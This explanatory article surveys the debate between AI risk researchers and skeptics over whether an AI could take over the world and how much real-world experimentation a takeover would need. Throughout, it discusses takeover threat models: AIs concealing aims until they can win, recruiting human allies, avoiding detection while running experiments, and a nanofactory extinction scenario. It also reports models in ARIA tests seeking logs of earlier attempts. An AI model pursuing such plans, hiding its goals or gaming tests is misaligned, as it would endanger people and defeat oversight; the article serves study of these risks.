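# How hard would it be for an AI to take over the world, and how much testing would it need? The dispute between AI risk researchers and skeptics

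## What the two sides claim

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Some prominent researchers regard it as a serious possibility. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, according to *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

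Skeptics doubt that an AI could take over the world, though many expect AI to become very capable. They think an AI would need a nearly flawless plan to overpower humanity, and that it could not develop one by thinking alone. It would also need long trial and error in the real world, which people would notice. Risk proponents, who think a takeover is a serious possibility, answer that a capable enough AI would need few experiments, could recover from its mistakes, or could gain power without a master plan.

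### Takeover, extinction and superintelligence

An AI takeover need not cause extinction, meaning the death of every human. AI systems would also have taken over if they held people captive or left them with no say in what happened next. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses a similarly broad notion in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), where "defeat" means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at upward of 90 percent unless there is an aggressive policy response. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks literal extinction is unlikely even if AIs with unintended goals take over, though he expects a large fraction of people to die in that case, as he explains in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025).

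Extinction and takeover need different arguments. Showing that no weapon could reach every island and mountain village makes extinction look harder, but it is almost no evidence against takeover, since a government can rule a country without reaching every village in it. In MIRI's account, much of the killing happens after humans can no longer effectively oppose the AI, when it puts air, water and land to other uses or builds machinery so fast that the waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable. Describing that stage doesn't answer skeptics about takeover, who dispute the earlier step in which humans lose control.

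A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. MIRI's definition is wider and covers all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones." If a system must outclass humanity's armies to count as superintelligent, the definition already settles most of the question of whether a superintelligence could win. It is safer to treat capability and power separately. Capability is what a system can do in its own tasks, and power is how much it can change the world. A chess engine, for example, has enormous capability but no power. Power depends on capability but also on resources, access and opponents.

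Some skeptics reject the concept of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) present their view as an alternative to treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In a later guide to their view, they call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

### Motive and ability

For a takeover to happen, an AI must aim at control and must also be able to get it. Most writing on AI risk dwells on the aim. Risk proponents often picture the possible AIs as points on a target, with the safe ones crowded into a tiny bullseye that developers will probably miss. In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who works as a computational physicist, put a second target beside that one. On it, the AIs that could conquer the world occupy the tiny bullseye, and it is the would-be conqueror that will probably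 miss. Development then becomes a race to see which bullseye AI hits first. Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | Does not aim at takeover | Aims at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot take over** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Can take over** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

A flawed tool may hurt people by accident or in the wrong hands, but the damage stays limited. A friendly superman could conquer the world but does not aim to. In the warning-shot case, an AI attacks and loses. People then watch AI systems more closely and spend more on safety research, so the next AI is less likely to try or to succeed. titotal also counts enslavement under the last case, "human extinction", so "takeover" would be a more exact label.

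To illustrate the table, titotal imagines that each new AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Nearly every AI would then land in the warning-shot cell, and humanity would get many warnings before facing an AI that could win. The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that at least some weak AIs would attack. titotal concedes that motive and ability may go together, because a weak AI might see that it would lose and not want to try. MIRI makes a related but more worrying argument that a system could keep its aim and behave well until it had a real chance, and that it would look like a flawed tool from outside.

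The table's main use is to separate two disputes that people tend to argue at once. The columns cover whether developers can give AI the right goals, and the rows cover how hard a takeover would be. A person can be pessimistic about one and optimistic about the other. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, for example, reviewed a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025). He accepts their argument that developers cannot predictably make AI follow human values, but rejects their belief that a superintelligent AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Karnofsky, on the other side, isolates the question of how hard a takeover would be. He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason," humans keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and then asks who would win.

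### The skeptic's case

"Skeptic" is a misleading word for several of the people who make this case. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), say they are not AI skeptics. They expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery within a few decades. Lee thinks it is complacent to dismiss superintelligence as too far off to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology adds that neither a disappointing new model nor a sudden breakthrough should much change anyone's opinion of their view, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. Skeptics of this sort can accept that AI has passed milestones in mathematics or programming without changing their position, unless a milestone also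 shows capability turning into power.

The skeptics argue that defeating humanity is very hard because it takes many steps, all of which have to go right. They say nobody, however clever, can compute those steps in advance. In their view, an AI could learn what it needs from experiments, but these would take time, produce mistakes and make the AI more likely to be discovered.

titotal points out that humans hold the resources, can live and wage war without computers or electricity, and will do drastic things under a serious threat. Developers can also inspect an AI throughout its development and delete it at any time until it rebels. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, objects to chess, the favorite analogy of risk proponents. Chess players start with equal armies, so a small edge in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. He recalls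 that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained little political power from it. Only governments could mobilize the resources that made the scientists' ideas useful. The three are a fair example of brilliant people who didn't gain power, but none of them was trying to seize it, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that was.

Humans would have AI on their side too. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people with powerful AI tools of their own. Lee asks whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

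A scenario that Yudkowsky published in 2022 illustrates the claim about many steps. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a tiny factory. The factory builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, but titotal counts four or five wildly difficult steps in it. If a plan has five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan has about a one in three chance of working. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the plan's chance falls to about one in thirty.

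A planner could improve those odds by working out each step beforehand, but the skeptics say there are limits to what thinking alone can work out. titotal argues that some steps, such as modeling how the new proteins would behave, would take more computation than is feasible, and Barak and Edelman argue that the chaos of human affairs makes long-range strategy less effective. Lee argues more broadly that living things, battles and elections are so complex that even the smartest planner has to try things and see what happens. titotal concludes that if a takeover needs extensive experiments, it will take much longer, the AI may blunder through bad luck, and people may detect the plan. The danger of detection depends on somebody watching and on the experiments looking different from ordinary laboratory work, so an AI that people had asked to do biology might not have to hide much.

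### The risk proponent's case

AI risk researchers start from the claim that AI capabilities will keep rising past the human level. They then argue that better thinking reduces the need for testing, that an AI could survive its mistakes, and that humans have no fixed defense to rely on.

MIRI cites the board game Go in support of the first claim. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player in three days, without seeing any human games. Hardware also supports the claim, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI can be as simple as plugging in more chips. Go shows that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at the human level. It is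 weaker evidence about the need for experiments, because a program can easily play millions of practice games, and nobody can practice a takeover that way.

MIRI's researchers describe a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, and so get through about two hundred years of scientific thinking every week. They concede that such a nation could not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because thinking faster does not speed up physical tests. But they think the amount of testing is partly a choice. Google's programmers try several designs a day because each test takes little time or money. Engineers who build space probes cannot do that, so they plan carefully, run simulations and get by with few real tests. MIRI's researchers argue that a very fast mind would have reason to work like those engineers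 on every project, since every test would seem slow to it. It would also favor very small machines or engineered microbes, because it could run experiments on them quickly.

MIRI argues that an AI could survive mistakes because it would not have to depend on a single fragile plan. A superintelligence could prepare and attempt many approaches at the same time, and only one would have to work. Ten attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance, give about a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, provided the attempts are independent. If the first failure alerts people and they shut down the rest, ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

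MIRI doubts that people could shut down the remaining AIs. It argues that defenders could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of the possibilities. Even clear evidence of danger might not lead to a halt, because careless developers could continue after others stopped, and because switching AI off would badly hurt an economy that depended on it. Karnofsky in Cold Takes expects some warning signs, but he compares them to the signs before a civil war, when people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance of success.

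Karnofsky also describes a way AI could take over without superintelligence or a brilliant plan, by only matching human ability at work a person could do remotely from a computer. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and something like 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Businesses would put the copies to work because it was profitable, and the copies would gain money, access and perhaps control of weapons in the ordinary course of things. They could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, which would make them harder to shut down. The estimate assumes that such AI arrives around 2036, and Karnofsky notes that a later date would mean more copies. The scenario also requires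 AIs across the world to side with one another against people. Without that coordination, the balance of power that Lee and others describe becomes relevant again.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. MIRI accepts that tests slow technology down, and Lee accepts that smarter people design better experiments. They disagree about how many experiments a takeover would need, how visible those experiments would be, and how many times an AI could fail before people stopped it. Lee also points out a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They hold that humans cannot build a safe superintelligence at the first attempt because nobody can predict a system that complex, yet they expect the superintelligence itself to design new forms of life very quickly. They can reply that a far better mind would predict far better, but the two sides dispute that too. Yudkowsky and Soares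 also address delay in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The topics listed in its *Resources for Chapter 6* include whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage.

### How the argument developed

- **2022:** Yudkowsky publishes the scenario of mail-order proteins and self-copying machines.
- **2022:** Barak and Edelman argue that long-term planning would give AI no decisive edge over people with AI tools.
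- **2023:** titotal sets out the two bullseyes and argues that almost no AI would be able to conquer the world.
- **2023:** The Forecasting Research Institute brings together 22 forecasters and experts who disagree about AI risk, a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, later summarize.
- **April 2025:** Narayanan and Kapoor publish their essay on AI as a normal technology.
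- **2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the most forceful statement of the case for extinction.

Nobody can settle the question by experiment, so both sides argue from indirect evidence. Some of it is theoretical, about what a planner can compute or foresee. Some is historical, such as small forces that conquered empires, coups that succeeded or failed, and species that humans wiped out. Researchers have also tested AI systems at forecasting, persuasion and laboratory work under controlled conditions, and the record of what AI systems do in ordinary use is growing.

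## Whether a takeover plan could be worked out without experiments

Drawing on computational physics, titotal argues that nobody can work out a takeover by thought alone because the calculations would take too long. An AI with internet access can look up the laws of physics, and current models can apply them to exam questions. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Designing a new machine or organism is harder because the designer has to predict how enormous numbers of particles will behave together.

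titotal calls a step in a plan "computable" if an AI could carry it out in the first few tries with little or no experimentation. Computer scientists use the word differently, for problems that some program could solve given unlimited time. In titotal's sense, a step is "incomputable" if the calculation would take too long or if it depends on facts the AI doesn't have.

### The limits of calculation

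titotal's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the color of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. Suppose someone gives an AI the chemical makeup and crystal structure of an unfamiliar material and asks for its band gap to within 1 percent. In principle the answer follows from a single formula, the Schrödinger equation. But every electron repels every other one, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. An exact solution has to cover every possible arrangement of all the electrons together.

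The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of electrons. If a physicist divides space into K points along each of its three dimensions, one electron has K³ possible positions, and N electrons have K³ᴺ joint arrangements. The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only 10 points per dimension, that gives 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer would have to store that many numbers before it could start solving the problem.

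Physicists therefore use approximations, and titotal compares two of them. The local density approximation (LDA) treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform soup, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW describes in more detail how the electrons affect one another, and its running time grows with the fourth power. titotal supposes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and that the two methods differ only in how they scale:

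| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. GW is slower and still inexact. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, its most careful version was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. A superintelligence might find a better approximation, but titotal points out that a good one may not exist.

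The argument shows that exact calculation is hopeless for any mind that uses ordinary computers, though titotal allows that quantum computers might one day help with some of these problems. It is much less clear that the approximations are near their limit, because the running times in the table depend on particular algorithms, and physicists already have versions of both methods that scale better for large systems.

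Protein folding is a useful comparison. Calculating a protein's shape from exact physics was just as hopeless, yet the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict many shapes well. titotal replies that the two problems may differ in difficulty, that AlphaFold is far from perfect, and that laboratories still need experiments alongside it. AlphaFold also got around the limit on computing by learning from a huge collection of protein structures that people had measured in experiments over decades. An AI could do the same wherever such data exist, but there would be much less data for a machine unlike anything people have built.

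titotal's test is also harder than the one an engineer faces. Guaranteeing 1 percent accuracy for any material at all is a very demanding standard, and an engineer only needs one material that works. The engineer can choose one whose properties people have already measured. The same is true of the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through many cities. Finding the very best route for a large number of cities can take impossibly long, but a fast method exists that always comes within 50 percent of it. A planner who can choose the problem, and who can accept a good answer in place of the best one, escapes much of the difficulty.

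An example from physics suggests that even rough calculations can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, though not to zero. titotal describes how physicists looking for a new material start with hundreds or thousands of candidates, discard perhaps 90 percent with a crude simulation, run better simulations on the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory.

Doing the calculations could also expose the plot. titotal notes that if a model secretly used half its computing power to model proteins, its developers would notice that it was slow. They might replace it, or investigate and find the plot. An AI that ran the calculations on computers elsewhere would avoid this problem, but it would first have to get access to them.

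### Missing information

Some answers can't be worked out even with unlimited computing, because the necessary facts are missing. titotal imagines an AI company employee who chats with a new model for a week. The employee has set the password that keeps the model off the internet, which is at most ten characters long. The model gets a month of computing and one try to guess the password, using only the chat.

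Lower-case letters and digits allow more than 10¹⁵ different passwords of ten characters. The model could do far better than chance, because people like to use words and names and the chat would reveal things like the employee's native language and rough age. Further progress would be much harder. To learn anything from an irritable reply, the model would have to work out how likely that reply was for each possible person with each possible password, while allowing for other causes such as a bad night's sleep or a row with the boss. titotal simplifies the brain to 100 billion on-off switches and lets only 1 percent of them vary, which still leaves two to the power of a billion possible brains. And the password might be the name of the employee's first cat, which a stranger chose before the family adopted it, in which case the chat would contain almost no information about it.

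The example shows that intelligence can't replace missing information. But it is a poor guide to what an AI would do, because titotal allows the AI only one way in. A real intruder could look for a flaw in the software, trick somebody into revealing the password, or try thousands of employees until it found one with an obvious password. AI models already take shortcuts of this kind. ARIA, a British research funding agency, asked models to discover the laws of invented worlds by experiment. Some looked for the logs of earlier attempts instead, and the testers had to isolate each attempt from the others, according to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026).

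### Physics from a few frames of video

Yudkowsky has long argued that people underestimate how much a better mind could learn from very little data. His 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, on the site Read the Sequences, makes this case with humans in the role of an AI and slow-thinking aliens in our role. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. The aliens send more pictures at ten-year intervals, and physicists work out much of how that universe behaves from the first few, while hardly any time passes for the aliens.

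Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since one more bit cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Even within that limit, twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a single webcam frame can contain millions of bits.

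titotal replies that very few of those bits have anything to do with gravity. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. For apples of 100 grams, half a meter apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The video fits many simpler explanations. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to believe in an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view, which is the Earth. More video wouldn't help much either, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

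Physicists settled these questions with instruments built for the purpose. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls with a delicate balance that he shielded from drafts. The evidence that favored Einstein over Newton included a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers had found through long series of careful observations. titotal also asked readers to deduce relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, without first saying that both were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

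The two writers are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky claims that relativity would be on the AI's list of hypotheses, and titotal shows that nothing in the video would give the AI reason to rank it higher. An AI could not build anything with a theory that it had no reason to prefer over thousands of others. Yudkowsky's upper limit also comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program that could have produced the data and favors the simpler ones. It needs infinite computing power, so it has the problem described on the previous pages. Yudkowsky is inclined to think that no mind will come close to making full use of its data, though he doesn't trust his ability to set limits on a superintelligence.

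The webcam example makes planning a takeover look artificially hard, and titotal agrees that no real AI would have so little data. It still shows that more data help only if they distinguish between rival explanations, and that people often have to build special equipment to get such data.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on a real AI. The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next, and it predicted the orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five sets of solar systems. The model had learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity, even though it had far more than three frames to work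 with.

The failure was fairly easy to fix. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a model of the same general type each planet's exact coordinates, whereas Vafa and colleagues had sorted the coordinates into thousands of bins. They also added noise during training so that the model learned to correct small errors. The model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, when it was given 100 earlier positions. With only the last two positions, it instead computed the gravitational force internally, and the researchers could read that force off almost exactly.

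These experiments used small models, so they show little about what a much more capable system could infer. They do show that a system can predict very well without finding the underlying law. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the version that fitted ellipses even made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces. The researchers also had to know the law in advance, both to choose the right restrictions and to recognize the force inside the model. An AI working on an unsolved problem would not have that knowledge.

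### Scoring the 2022 scenario

titotal applies the argument to the scenario that Yudkowsky published in 2022, in which mail-order proteins assemble into a tiny factory and its products kill everyone at once. For each step, titotal guesses whether an AI could get it right in the first few tries without real experiments:

| Step | Could an AI do it without experiments? |
|---|---|
| Get people to help without suspecting anything | Yes, though a small risk of exposure remains |
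| Design proteins that form a working factory | Unlikely |
| Use that factory to build a more advanced one | Not without mistakes, but mistakes here cost little |
| Make a weapon that works on every human body | Probably not |
| Strike everywhere on Earth at the same moment | Probably not |

titotal's doubts about the factory follow from the earlier argument. Predicting the shape of one protein is far easier than predicting how many proteins will work together as a machine. If the machine also has to respond to electrical signals, its designer has to predict its electrical properties, which brings back the quantum calculations. Each uncertain model then rests on another one. The last two steps fail for a different reason, which is that human bodies and the Earth's surface vary too much for anyone to model all of them. titotal also suspects that factories of this kind may be impossible to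 build at all.

titotal puts the chance that at least one step would need experiments at more than 99 percent. That sounds extremely confident, but moderate confidence about each of the three doubtful steps is enough to produce it. If each has an 80 percent chance of needing experiments, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. The steps probably aren't independent, though. An AI that had found a far better way to model complicated systems might solve all three with it. If the three steps stood or fell together, the combined figure would be only 80 percent.

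Two of the doubtful steps, making a weapon that works on every human body and striking everywhere at once, are also necessary only if the plan is to kill everyone in a single attack. So titotal's 99 percent is a judgment about one very ambitious plan and doesn't apply to takeover in general.

titotal accepts much of this. The 99 percent applies to the 2022 scenario, and titotal says that it doesn't make world domination incomputable, that a real AI would probably choose another plan, and that people should examine better plans in the same way. But titotal also thinks the scenario's weakness is evidence. Yudkowsky chose it as his lower bound after thinking about the subject for about two decades. If his chosen example fails, perhaps the others fail too.

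Risk proponents can answer that a superintelligence would think of plans people haven't thought of. That is a fair reason not to treat the failure of one plan as the failure of all of them, but on its own it would protect any claim about superintelligence from any objection. titotal gives the example of a claim that an AI would kill everyone within a minute of being switched on. If somebody proves that one method wouldn't work, replying that the AI would think of another does not make the claim any more believable. Both sides would learn more from working through several plausible plans in detail than from arguing about who has to prove what.

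### What experiments would cost an AI

An AI that couldn't calculate its way to victory could still do experiments, at the price of delay, mistakes and possible discovery.

A fully calculated plan might take days or weeks because everything would work the first time, and people would have almost no chance to react. A plan that needed experiments would take much longer. If the proteins failed to form a factory, the AI would have to find out why. That might mean renting or buying a laboratory, hiring staff and inventing a cover story. It would then have to wait for each result before planning the next experiment. Better tools might speed this up, but the AI couldn't use the tiny factory to run the experiments needed to invent it.

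Approximations also lead to mistakes, even if the AI reasons perfectly from what it knows. It might not know that the janitor at the laboratory is suspicious by nature. A device might go off early because of a chemical reaction that nobody had predicted. The AI could recover from some of these mistakes, but others would reveal what it was doing.

titotal considers discovery the most important cost. As long as people don't know about the plan, the AI can gather resources without opposition and get help from people who have no idea whom they are working for. Each experiment puts that at risk, and the risk adds up. If each experiment has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, ten of them give about a 10 percent chance of exposure and a hundred give 63 percent. With a chance of 0.1 percent each, a hundred experiments give less than 10 percent. How well people watch therefore matters as much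 as how many experiments the AI needs. For this reason titotal proposes monitoring for experiments by AI as a safety measure, with trusted AI systems helping to do the monitoring.

A cautious AI could also choose how many experiments to run. Running fewer would increase the risk that its plan fails, while running more would increase the risk of discovery. titotal's argument shows that the AI would probably face this choice, but not that every option would be a bad one.

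### How thinking could replace experiments

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one hour spent inside. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip would still take an hour and 12 minutes, which is only two and a half times faster. Even instant travel would not shorten the hour in the store.

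Travel here stands for thinking, and the hour in the store stands for experiments. If experiments take up a third of a research project's time, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only three times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares's case therefore depends on shrinking the time experiments take. If better thinking lets an AI skip half of the experiments and do the rest in half the time, the hour in the store becomes 15 minutes, and with instant travel the trip is 12 times faster than the original.

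They list several ways to do this. A clever researcher may see that old observations already contain the answer, or find a faster test that is just as reliable. The researcher can also run many quick, rough tests side by side, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterward, which a mind that thinks very fast could do quickly. The researcher can also build equipment that does experiments faster, for example by getting a laboratory to do in one order what would otherwise take many. Sometimes the researcher can skip the test. If there are ten plausible answers, it may be possible to build a device that works whichever one is correct.

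These are all real techniques, and human scientists use most of them, but each works only under certain conditions. Robots can learn from simulations because engineers understand the mechanics of moving parts well enough to simulate them. A hundred rough tests give a reliable answer only if their errors are independent. If the tests share a flaw, they will all be wrong in the same way. Designing for every possibility works when there are few of them. One unknown with ten possible answers may be manageable, but five such unknowns give 100,000 combinations.

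The techniques also save time more than they protect secrecy. Running a hundred tests side by side takes no longer than running one, but it requires more equipment and more people, any of whom might notice something. Combining tests or relying on old data would reduce both the delay and the risk of detection.

The tests by ARIA give some idea of how good AI models have become at planning experiments. The agency built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, so that no model could have read about them. The models had three to six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world and all but one in a world built around cause and effect. In the physics, genetics and ecology worlds, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each found at most three of the five laws, and no model found them all. These were each model's best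 results out of three attempts.

Scores rose sharply in the six months before June 2026, and newer models would probably do better. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that more capable AI learns more from each experiment. But the simulated instruments gave their results instantly, so the test doesn't show how much an AI could speed up experiments in the real world.

### Einstein, space probes and the human genome

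Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to history, mainly to the example of Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They say eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data, by measuring how the sun bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse. In their view, the delay did not hold up real progress, because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could see that it was right.

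Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, about three and a half years before the eclipse, not eight. The eight years are counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how far starlight would bend, which was only half the correct value. German astronomers went to Crimea to test it during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned them. If they had succeeded, they would have found that his prediction was wrong. Einstein corrected it in 1915 without the test.

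That part of the story favors Yudkowsky and Soares. Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift since 1859, and for more than half a century no one could explain it. But even Einstein went wrong at first. In 1913 he developed a different theory of gravity, and he held on to it for about two years although it gave the wrong figure for Mercury. Old measurements helped him see that his later theory was better. He needed few new experiments because generations of astronomers had already made the observations.

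Generalizing from a law of physics to engineering is also risky. A fundamental law can fit on one line, and mathematical elegance can help someone find it. A living cell contains thousands of kinds of parts, and evolution did not select them for elegance. Nobody could work out from first principles which parts a particular cell has, so finding out requires observation.

Some AI researchers doubt that today's systems could do what Einstein did. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that Einstein had little data to go on, and concludes that he must have made a creative leap to new starting assumptions. Zahavy thinks language models can find patterns and prove theorems, but that their design rules out such leaps.

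Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed a way to test this in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on texts from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. Zhang (2026) describes some early attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. One researcher trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists at the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually failed.

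Those failures are weak evidence about more powerful systems. The developers of talkie, a model trained only on English texts written before 1931, believed it was the largest of its kind when they released it. *Introducing talkie* reports that it has just 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Another difficulty is that later material can leak into the training data. Zhang reports that, because of such a leak, a model with a 1930 cutoff could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

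Mathematics offers stronger evidence of what AI can do by reasoning alone. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped test the orbit model, called the result genuine conceptual progress, although it combined ideas already in the literature. This makes it harder to argue that AI can only repeat what it has read. But a mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, so success in mathematics doesn't show that an AI could succeed in biology or engineering without experiments.

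Yudkowsky and Soares also use space probes, MIRI's example of getting by with few real tests. They add that engineers pack a probe with instruments they can control from Earth, so they can try a new idea without a new launch. Careful planning of this kind can work very well. Both of NASA's Viking landers reached the surface of Mars safely in 1976, on the agency's first attempts. But the engineers had already tested the parachutes high in the Earth's atmosphere and the other systems on the ground. NASA had also learned from failures, including the first six probes of its Ranger program to the Moon, none of which completed its mission.

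Careful planning let engineers succeed with few full-scale attempts, but they still tested the parts many times. An AI couldn't rehearse a whole takeover, but it might test parts of its plan in the same way, and each test might look harmless to anyone who didn't know its purpose.

GPS is a similar case. *If Anyone Builds It* says the engineers prepared for two possibilities by giving the satellites one clock that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, saw that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched it on. The engineers did design for both possibilities, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but they also ran an experiment to see which was right.

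The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all human DNA, shows that people can remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and about $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers sequenced most of the genome in 1999 and 2000, thanks to more and faster machines, and spent the final years filling gaps and correcting errors. Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that most of the genome was mapped in the last two years. About 8 percent was still missing when the project ended, and scientists did not complete the genome until 2022.

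The Human Genome Project's later history supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than its schedule does. A laboratory can now read a person's genome in less than a day, so measurements that once took years can become thousands of times faster. But scientists and engineers needed many years and many experiments to develop the sequencing machines. Reading DNA is also much easier than understanding it. Two decades after the project ended, biologists still can't look at an unfamiliar stretch of DNA and reliably say what it does.

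### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess", which Lee quotes in Understanding AI, is that a superintelligence would take less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and start designing new forms of life. They describe trees as factories that copy themselves and turn air into wood, and argue that an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for its own purposes.

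Lee's objection that this clashes with their own account of AI relies on the book's distinction between crafting an AI and growing one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people grew modern AI, by letting an automatic process adjust enormous numbers of values until the system performed well, rather than crafting it from an understanding of how intelligence works. They compare this process to evolution, which gave peacocks long tails that make it harder to escape from predators. They write that if evolution ran again from a similar starting point, the result would be very different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are."

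Lee points out that living things are also grown. If intelligence, however great, isn't enough to predict how a grown system will turn out, a superintelligence should have the same trouble with new organisms that people have with AI. It would have to make them and see what happened, which is slow and prone to error.

The objection weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but the two claims do not flatly contradict each other. The remark about peacocks concerns predicting what evolution will produce, whereas someone designing an organism can start from an existing one, change a few things and keep what works. People bred dogs and wheat for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA. A designer of organisms also may need only one design that does one job, whereas people want an AI that behaves well in every situation, including untested ones.

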